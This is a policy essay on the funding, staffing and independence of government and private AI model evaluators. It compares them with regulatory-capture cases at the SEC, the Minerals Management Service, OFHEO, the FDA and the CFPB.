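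The British record shows that a government team outside the company can find flaws that the developer's own testers missed or had not yet reached. This weakens a common objection to a testing requirement, that officials would only repeat the company's work more slowly. UK AISI has also released its testing software, Inspect, so that researchers elsewhere can use and criticise it. If an evaluator publishes neither its findings nor its methods, legislators have to take its competence on trust, which is hard when a developer's engineers are telling them that the tests are useless.

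### Careers in both directions

Many of the people who can test advanced models learned how at companies that build them. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The American centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. The centre lost a director with experience at two leading developers when the White House removed Collin Burns.

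One fear about the revolving door between government and industry is that officials will go easy on companies they have worked for or hope to join. But companies may also hire officials for their skill, which gives officials who want to display it a reason to be tough. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested both ideas on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Just under a third of the lawyers left for private law firms.

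The researchers looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive. They did not use wins and losses, which would have revealed little because 93 percent of the cases settled. In cases with damages, the lawyers who later joined private firms had obtained more than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

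SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. When a lawyer's future firm was at the 75th percentile of the researchers' scale of specialisation rather than the middle, damages were 28 percent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 percent more likely and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4 percent more likely. These firms presumably wanted people who knew how to fight an SEC case. Lawyers who later joined such firms were milder on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Connections may have mattered more to those employers.

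The study covers only what happened after the SEC filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who helped a future employer by dropping an investigation early. More capable lawyers may also have won more and received better job offers, although the researchers tried to control for ability. The findings do not extend to senior SEC officials or to the people who write the agency's rules.

Officials can also help companies after leaving government. When the SEC has questions about a company's filing, it sends a comment letter, and the company may respond by amending the filing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32 percent lower odds of amending their filings than those using other lawyers. The effect came mainly from lawyers who had left the SEC recently. The researchers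 took this as a sign that the lawyers benefited from knowing people still at the agency. Recent leavers also know the current rules better, so that knowledge could explain part of the difference.

Banking regulators have had trouble keeping their most educated staff. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 profiles of current and former American banking regulators from a professional networking site. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. More people left for the private sector when the economy was doing well. Part of the decline in retention may not be real, because someone who spent only a year at an agency in 1988 might no longer list the job.

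Lucca and colleagues also compared staff movements with the strictest enforcement actions in each state. More regulators moved to banks during periods of heavy enforcement, the opposite of what would be expected if they were trading leniency for jobs. The researchers thought this fitted another explanation, that people learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge to industry. Under that explanation, regulators might favour needlessly complex rules rather than leniency. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that such broad data cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

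These studies give some support for hiring testers from AI companies. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. But testers differ from SEC lawyers in ways that make their next job a greater concern than their last one. The SEC lawyers went to law firms with many clients, whereas a tester's next employer may well be one of the few developers whose models they have tested. A tester can also do a developer a favour early and without drawing attention, by leaving a difficult question out of the test.

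Testers also depend less on a developer's opinion of their work when they can publish their results. A tester who finds a serious flaw can then show the finding to universities, security firms and other developers. If the results stay secret, only the developer and a few officials know how good the work was.

Governments could require former testers to wait before joining a developer, or forbid the move. deHaan and colleagues warn that if the revolving door were closed, the SEC would probably have to pay more or would find it harder to hire the best lawyers. A cheaper rule would bar new recruits from testing their former employer's models for a year or two, but a small body might find even that difficult. If three people on a five-person cyber team came from OpenAI, only two could test its next model. A body with more staff can more easily hire from industry and still keep people out of tests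 where they have a conflict of interest.

### The Minerals Management Service

Before 2010 the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, approved drilling permits and enforced the safety rules. On 20 April 2010 gas and oil escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven people. More than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. That May President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. In January 2011 the commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, but also found that the government had been unprepared to oversee them.

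The number of Gulf wells producing oil or gas in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. According to a report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, an Interior Department review board found that offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982 while the regulatory staff had fallen by a third. MMS had 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf and five for 23 platforms off the West Coast. The board also found that operators constantly pressed overworked inspectors not to cite them for violations.

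Many of the inspectors lacked the training to resist a technical argument. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) describes a paper by the Commission's staff that criticised out-of-date training and a cosy relationship with the industry. William Reilly, co-chairman of the Commission, said that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast of the profoundly sophisticated technologies" of deepwater drilling. MMS also competed with the oil companies for qualified engineers, and a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2010 heard that it had trouble recruiting them.

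An agency in this position tends to adopt rules written by industry. Two weeks after the blowout, MMS finished a regulation on controlling undersea pressure in deepwater wells. Eilperin and Higham (2010), in *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure*, reported that MMS had not written the regulation, and that it had adopted rules it didn't write dozens of times before. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, maintained about 500 technical standards while also lobbying on regulation. Adopting these standards could be sensible, since industry engineers probably knew more than anyone at MMS about many of the subjects they covered, but MMS was poorly equipped to notice what the standards left out.

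The gaps mattered at Macondo, where the crew of the Deepwater Horizon misread the results of a negative-pressure test. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside a well before leaving it and watches whether oil or gas pushes in, which would mean that the cement has not sealed the well. MMS had never required the test or set a procedure for it, according to a passage from the Commission's main report that a law blog reprinted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement.

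The National Commission listed nine decisions that made the well riskier, each of which had a safer alternative. MMS had approved one of them, a plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed in seawater. A good engineer at MMS might have questioned that plan. But BP and its contractors made most of the other decisions without asking the agency, some of them on the rig as the work went on. Better inspectors could not have corrected choices they never saw, unless the rules had made companies report them or manage their risks differently.

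### A rule that MMS could not get

Under several administrations, MMS tried to introduce a broader remedy, a rule requiring companies to manage safety across all their activities, including their contractors' work, under a single documented system. The industry opposed the rule, and MMS did not adopt it until September 2010, five months after the explosion. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report* quotes the Commission's observation that this was almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach, the "safety case". Under that approach, a company must show the regulator that it can control the risks of a particular operation.

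Industry opposition also kept MMS from getting the accident data it needed to spot dangerous trends. When the agency proposed that companies report more, API objected, and companies complained about the cost and the overlap with their existing reports to the Coast Guard. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews proposed regulations, agreed with them about the cost, and the proposal failed. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. American offshore drilling had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which led the Commission to suspect that many injuries went unreported.

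These two episodes are stronger evidence of capture than the borrowed standards. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, accepts that an agency may adopt a policy the industry favours without ignoring the public interest. But he would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts health, safety and environmental policies that the industry has proposed. Carpenter and Moss would ask for proof that the industry caused a shift away from the public interest. On the safety-management and reporting rules, the Commission identified what the agency had wanted, who opposed it and what happened next. It did not show that the companies meant to put the public at risk, and they may have thought the rules were a waste of money.

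More engineers would have helped MMS answer the complaints about cost, and perhaps design a reporting rule that didn't duplicate the Coast Guard's, but they could not have made the White House approve the rule. Companies also persuaded members of Congress and other politicians to step in and shorten the agency's reviews of drilling plans and permits, which would have left its experts less time to use their skill. MMS also faced constant pressure to raise lease revenue. Bob Graham, the Commission's other chairman, called its regulators "consistently outmatched" and said that revenue had repeatedly taken priority over safety (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

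To address both weaknesses, the Commission proposed salary scales for engineers and inspectors like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, with its own legal powers and a director appointed for five or six years. The Obama administration had already begun to separate safety enforcement from leasing and revenue collection. Graham and Reilly thought this separation was too weak because the new divisions still answered to the same senior official, who could again come under pressure to speed up drilling.

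## Who pays for evaluation

The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted oil companies to pay for their own regulation through fees, so that the safety agency would depend less on annual funding from Congress. Anyone who can cut an evaluator's funding can limit its tests without changing its legal powers. How easily AI developers can do this depends on where the money comes from.

Most public bodies depend on appropriations that the legislature approves one year at a time. A company that wants a weaker evaluator needs only a few allies on the committee that writes the spending bill. Those allies can weaken the evaluator by keeping its funding flat while its work grows, without anyone having to vote against testing.

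Fees move the cost of evaluation to the regulated firms, and the evaluator's budget can grow with the number of products. But firms that pay expect something in return, usually faster reviews, and they can bargain for it whenever the law that authorises the fees comes up for renewal.

Congress can also fund an agency through a permanent statute that sets the source and formula, so the money arrives without a yearly vote. To cut off the funding, an opponent then has to change the law, persuade a court to strike it down, or hope for an agency head who doesn't want the money.

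### The American centre's budget

Press reports put the American centre's annual funding at either $10 million or $15 million. The $10 million figure is its appropriation. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allots "up to $10,000,000" to the centre, and FedScoop reports that it received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

The $15 million figure includes a loan. According to IFP, a think tank that has costed the centre's work, the centre also got $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. That added $5 million a year to the centre's other funding of about $10 million. The loan was for a narrower purpose than the centre's general work, and fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September. Unless something replaces the loan, the centre is back to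 about $10 million a year.

The centre may also have to repay some of the loan. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that in February 2024 the fund began requiring repayment of at least half of any new investment, and in May 2025 it moved towards full repayment. If similar terms apply to the centre, part of its extra money was an advance on later budgets.

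The two figures also explain why comparisons with Britain differ. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, that is about $88 million, or 5.9 times the American centre's $15 million with the loan and 8.8 times its $10 million without it. Transformer counted the loan and wrote that the British institute had almost six times the American centre's funding. The Associated Press left it out and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, slightly more than the share at this exchange rate.

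Neither ratio adjusts for the size of the two governments. IFP calculates that the American centre would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does. The British institute also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which its £66 million could not buy.

No comparable figure is available for the EU AI Office. The office is part of a Commission department, so much of its cost is mixed with the Commission's spending on staff and digital programmes. This makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the Commission moves money away from model testing.

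### Three proposals for 2027 and a ceiling

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, an $11 million base plus $16 million for faster testing and other work. NIST told its advisers in June that the increase was part of $17 million in extra AI spending. According to IFP, officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

The House Appropriations Committee offered much less. Its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would give the centre "up to $15,000,000", which sets a maximum but no minimum. NIST would have to use some of that for grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The bill would also cut NIST as a whole by $547 million, so the centre's parent would have little to spare if the centre ran short of money.

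The Senate's appropriators published their science proposals on 13 November. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reported that these included modest increases for the National Science Foundation and for NASA's science, unlike the House's proposals. The government was then running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the 2027 levels as still unsettled.

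Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law has a different limit. It authorises $20 million a year, which permits Congress to spend that money but does not provide it. Transformer reports that a House procedural rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. Transformer's sources said the rule blocked attempts to go higher before anyone could formally introduce them.

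In FedScoop's account, however, Obernolte did offer his $100 million amendment before withdrawing it because there was no firm estimate. Both accounts could be true, since a sponsor who knows the rules forbid an amendment may prefer to give a more diplomatic reason for withdrawing it. At a hearing in July, Obernolte still said the centre would need closer to $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had already said she would have supported the increase.

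The president's budget therefore proposed more funding than the ceiling allowed, and the bill's Republican sponsor and the committee's senior Democrat also supported more. There is no evidence that a developer lobbied for the ceiling. But the ceiling shows that a developer that wanted to keep the centre small would have to persuade only a few people.

### Why OpenAI asked for a bigger centre

Developers have so far lobbied for more government spending on testing. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to ask for more funding for testing at the Commerce Department. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that the company also wanted the department to add scientists who specialise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

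Altman also asked Congress to reject any requirement for government approval before a model's release. The two requests support each other, because a senator who worries about dangerous releases has less reason to insist on a licence if the centre can plainly test models well. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* described the visit as an attempt to let the government examine models without that examination becoming "a gate".

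OpenAI would probably also gain in more ordinary ways. A larger testing team might need fewer than the 30 days that Trump's executive order allows for voluntary testing, and customers give more weight to a favourable result if the tester is competent.

OpenAI's position later changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that by September the company wanted binding federal rules, including alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) that a model must pass before deployment. The article adds that a well-resourced developer already did everything on OpenAI's list. Even so, OpenAI had moved somewhat from asking only for money to asking for mandatory evaluations.

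OpenAI's support for funding the centre is not a reason for Congress to refuse the money, but there is a risk that the centre will come to depend on that support. In June, OpenAI argued for a testing body that could not stop a release. If the centre gained that power, its best-connected supporters might stop backing its budget.

### What a thorough test costs

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Much of the cost of testing one depends on how long the tester lets it try, which evaluators measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, reports what happened when researchers raised the token limit and reran the same tests.

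On the institute's cyber tasks, agents' success rate rose steadily as the token limit increased. About 8 percent of the tasks required a limit of at least 10 million tokens, and some required 50 million. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Earlier tests had a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

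The researchers also estimated each model's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes four times out of five. For the best models, raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened that horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 percent steeper. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance, probably because it had no good way to check its own answers.

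An evaluator that stops its tests early for lack of money will tend to report that a model is less dangerous than it is. The developer benefits even if it never asked for lenient testing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report capability as a function of the computing power they allowed. This would at least show readers when a test had stopped while scores were still rising.

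The briefing gives allowances in tokens and no prices, so any estimate of cost needs assumptions. These are the ones used here:

- A cyber test consists of 78 tasks, the number in one of UK AISI's analyses. The model attempts each task 10 times and uses its full allowance of 50 million tokens every time.
- A million tokens cost $5 on average. The table also gives results for $25.
- The evaluator runs biological and chemical tests that each use as many tokens as the cyber test.
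- The work takes 400 staff days, as in the earlier example of an NSA review. One employee works 220 days a year and costs $350,000 including overheads, which is IFP's estimate.
- The body spends a quarter of its budget on running evaluations, and the rest on developing tests, research, standards and other work. IFP's plan gives a similar share to monitoring and evaluation.

The cyber test then uses 39 billion tokens, which cost $195,000. Tokens for all three tests cost $585,000 and staff cost about $636,000, for a total of roughly $1.2 million per model. The table shows how many such evaluations each budget would cover in a year, to the nearest whole number.

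| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Evaluations at $5 per million tokens | At $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The American centre's appropriation | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| $15 million | The same with the loan, or the House proposal for 2027 | 3 | 1 |
| $20 million | The limit in Obernolte's bill | 4 | 1 |
| $27 million | The White House request for 2027 | 6 | 2 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | 17 | 6 |
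| $88 million | UK AISI's £66 million | 18 | 6 |

These numbers are rough. Some of the assumptions overstate the cost of testing, since an agent that solves a task early stops using tokens, and question-and-answer tests in chemistry need far fewer. Other assumptions understate it. UK AISI estimates that work that would take a person a week can use billions of tokens, and a single attempt using 2 billion would cost $10,000 even at the lower price.

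The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It had received roughly $35 million by then, counting three years of appropriations and the loan in proportion to the time that had passed. If it spent a quarter of that on evaluations, each cost about $220,000, less than a fifth of the cost in the example. Some of the 40 were probably quick tests of models anyone could download. The centre may also have spent more than a quarter of its money on evaluations, or had help from developers.

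A developer could easily help by not charging for tokens. In the example, this would cut the bill by nearly half, or by more than 80 percent at the higher price. But an evaluator that relied on free tokens would again need the developer's goodwill, especially for the longest and most revealing tests. A testing requirement could solve this by making the developer supply a stated amount of computing with the model.

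Better methods might also reduce the cost. UK AISI is trying to use cheaper runs to predict how a model would perform with a large allowance, and to find the smallest allowance that still gives a meaningful result.

IFP estimates the American centre could do a basic version of its job for $26 million a year and the full job for $84 million. By its figures, the White House request would pay for basic evaluations of critical risks but leave the centre little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, but it published its method, and its larger estimate is close to what Britain already spends.

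### Fannie Mae and its overseer's budget

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress chartered to buy home loans from lenders, so that lenders have money for new ones. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to make sure the two companies stayed solvent. They paid OFHEO's costs, but it could spend only what Congress approved each year. OFHEO therefore had the same weaknesses as an agency funded by appropriations, even though cutting its budget saved taxpayers nothing.

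In 2006 OFHEO published the report of a long examination of Fannie Mae's accounts and management. Using the company's internal documents, the examiners described how its lobbyists had worked to keep OFHEO short of money and its budget subject to the yearly appropriations process. They concluded that senior managers wanted OFHEO to depend on Fannie Mae for information and expertise so heavily that the company would more or less regulate itself. In McCarty's model, a firm gains from this kind of ignorance in its regulator.

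The lobbying became more pointed once the examination began. According to the same report, Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to get Congress to ask the housing department's inspector general to investigate OFHEO. They also sought a clause in a spending bill that would withhold part of OFHEO's money until the government replaced its director, Armando Falcon.

OFHEO had reason to put Fannie Mae, its opponent, in a bad light, and the company settled the resulting case without admitting or denying the findings. But the internal documents show both what the company did and what it wanted, as Carpenter and Moss's standard requires.

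The late campaign failed. OFHEO published its first findings on the accounts in September 2004. That December, the SEC agreed that Fannie Mae had broken accounting rules, and the company's chief executive left the same month. Congress had kept OFHEO small while few people outside the mortgage business knew it existed, but gave it considerably more money after the scandals at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

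In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with a new agency that could charge the companies fees without approval from congressional appropriators. Six weeks later the government had to take control of both companies. With more money, OFHEO might have noticed their problems sooner, but the 1992 law had also set their minimum capital very low, which more funding could not have changed.

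### Fees and deadlines at the drug regulator

In the early 1990s, drug companies often waited more than two years for the FDA to decide on a new medicine. The FDA wanted more reviewers, but Congress did not want to pay for them. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees and the FDA accepted target times for its decisions. The standard target was 12 months at first and later 10, with six months for the most important drugs.

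GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Patients benefit when a good drug arrives a year earlier. By the early 2020s, fees covered roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on its human drugs programme.

Carpenter and three colleagues found in a 2003 study that the number of reviewers explained the faster approvals better than the source of their pay. Congress could probably have achieved most of the same improvement by hiring reviewers with tax money. The fees mattered politically because they made companies willing to support a larger regulator.

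The fees also gave the companies a regular chance to bargain with the FDA. The authority to charge them expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with industry representatives and sends the result to Congress. If the fees lapsed, the FDA would have to dismiss a large part of its review staff, so it cannot easily abandon these talks. Since 2007 it has had to publish minutes of them, which lets patients' groups see what the companies asked for.

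Companies also had a say in how the fees were spent. At first the FDA could use them to review new drugs but not to monitor for harm after approval. Congress loosened this limit in 2002 and removed most of it in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to raise the risk of heart attacks. An AI evaluator under a similar restriction could spend its fees on testing models before release, but not on finding out how people used them afterwards.

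The targets also affected when the FDA made decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), found that approvals had become concentrated in the last weeks before the deadlines. It also compared how drugs approved in the final two months and drugs approved at other times fared once patients were taking them.

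In the original results, the odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimates were imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledged errors, corrected the data and defended their main finding. The original ratios are therefore no longer reliable estimates of the size of the effect. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published another study that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

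The association could have another cause, since reviewers may take longest over the drugs with the most doubtful evidence, and those drugs would cause more trouble on any timetable. But the 2012 study found signs that deadlines cut short the final discussions between the FDA and its outside advisers. Deadlines probably did some harm, though the evidence doesn't show how much, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefit to people whom faster approval helped.

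Under Gottheimer's bill, a model could go on the market because the evaluator missed a deadline, whereas a missed review target doesn't put a drug on the market. If the AI evaluator were also funded by fees, developers could press for a shorter deadline each time the fees came up for renewal.

Relying on fees would also be riskier in an industry with so few firms. Raising $100 million from five developers would cost each of them $20 million a year, a small expense for the largest. But each would supply a fifth of the budget, so a developer that delayed its models or left the market could force the evaluator to dismiss staff. Congress could reduce this risk by charging every large developer a share of its revenue, whether or not it had a model under review, and by excluding the length of the review period from fee negotiations.

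### A budget that Congress did not have to renew

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and other financial firms, an unusually secure income. The bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must pay that amount up to a cap. The cap was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Congress remembered the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) and wanted a regulator that banks could not deprive of money through the appropriations committees.

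Lenders challenged the arrangement in court instead. In a suit over a CFPB rule, a trade association for payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans, argued that the bureau's funding violated the Constitution's requirement that money leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. An appeals court agreed in 2022 and threw out the rule. If the bureau had ultimately lost, everything else it had done could have been endangered.

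The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that allows the government to spend money from a particular source for particular purposes. The 2010 law did that, even though it set no yearly amount. Congress could therefore fund an AI evaluator in much the same way if it named a source and a purpose.

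The bureau's funding became insecure within a year of the ruling. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting head. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had about $710 million, and he ordered staff to stop most of their work. The administration then tried to dismiss around 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight with their union.

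In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent, cutting the most the bureau could draw that year from $823 million to about $446 million. The original law had protected the bureau from a yearly vote on its funding but could not stop a later Congress from passing a new law.

That November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not draw any money. Under the 2010 law, the bureau's funding comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The Federal Reserve had been paying out more in interest than it took in since 2022, so the department's lawyers concluded that it had no earnings to share. A federal judge rejected this reading at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

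Financial firms had fought the bureau for years, and many welcomed its retreat. That does not show that they caused Vought's decisions, since he had long objected to the bureau himself. But once a president had appointed someone who shared their view, they did not need to persuade an appropriations committee.

The drafters of the 2010 law worried that Congress would refuse to pay, and left the request to a director who they assumed would want the money. A statute for an AI evaluator could instead make the payment automatic and require the head of the body to spend a minimum amount on testing. It should also avoid tying the money to a word like "earnings", which government lawyers can reinterpret in a bad year.

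## Handing the tests to private assessors

Private spending on AI tests may soon far exceed what the US government spends on them. In September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years to evaluating models from inside AI companies, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, 20 times the American centre's appropriation. A government that can't hire enough testers could let private organisations run the tests while its own staff supervise.

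### How the proposal works

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government licenses several private regulators and companies choose among them. In 2025, Ball turned this into a plan for AI. A licensed private body would audit each developer that joined every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by customers misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

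Developers might all choose the most lenient assessor. Ball proposes letting the government revoke that assessor's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every developer it had certified, including those that had done nothing wrong. The threat gives developers a reason to avoid a lax assessor. But if one assessor had certified three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, and officials would be under great pressure to find a milder solution.

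Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would take the choice away from developers. Their model for what can go wrong is the credit rating industry before 2008. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Their design for independent verification organizations (IVOs) divides the work as follows:

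- **Licensing.** An oversight body decides which assessors qualify, for which kinds of test, and inspects samples of their work.
- **Selection and payment.** A separate fund collects compulsory fees from companies, picks the assessor for each job and pays it.
- **Access.** The assessor writes a plan before testing that lists the evidence it needs. An arbitrator settles disputes. If evidence is still missing, the assessor can report that it was unable to reach a conclusion, so a developer cannot earn a pass by withholding documents.
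- **Results.** The developer and the oversight body receive the full report, and regulators receive it when the developer has to fix something. The public gets a short statement of what the assessor tested, the result and its limits.

This would remove most of a developer's influence over its assessor. It would also require an overseer who can tell a good test from a bad one, and an arbitrator who can judge whether an assessor needs to see a given training record. The state would need fewer experts under this plan, but it would still need some, and governments are short of people with these skills.

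### California's SB 813

California passed SB 813, a law on designating IVOs, in September 2026, after the bill had lost most of its force over 18 months. Kalkar and colleagues note that Connecticut had enacted a pilot programme for up to five IVOs in May. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026), the source of the California bill was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his plan.

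CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes successive drafts of the bill. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. A later version dropped that presumption and created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

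Amendments to the bill on 24 August also removed the commission and the state's task of writing minimum and advanced safety standards, and made it explicit that no developer needed an assessment. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the amendments in a letter to the bill's author the next day but still opposed the bill. It argued that the state was licensing auditors before deciding what they should audit, and that the bill set no minimum experience for them.

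These criticisms are fair, although the amendments the association welcomed had made the first one stronger. Its letter doesn't show that it caused the amendments, or that OpenAI agreed with everything in the letter. But a developer can promise to admit evaluators it chooses while its trade association opposes a system in which the state approves them.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control.

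The ban on payment by result does not address a more common pressure on auditors, the hope of getting next year's contract. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at any company. SB 813 does not require an assessor that finds a serious flaw to tell the state.

Developers do get some benefit from an assessment. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance feared that this would push companies into buying audits as legal protection. That may turn out to be the law's main effect, since it otherwise only licenses auditors and doesn't require anyone to hire them. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028.

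### Evaluators inside the companies

Three days after the governor signed SB 813, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which the law didn't require. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

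The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. In October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Later that week Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

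Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than most outside testers have had, and better than Anthropic gives other evaluators. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review, which gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company.

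In a separate study, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but only Anthropic and METR know whether each redaction was made for those reasons. Anthropic did let METR publish the finding, even though it was unflattering to a company whose chief executive had just called for a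 slowdown.

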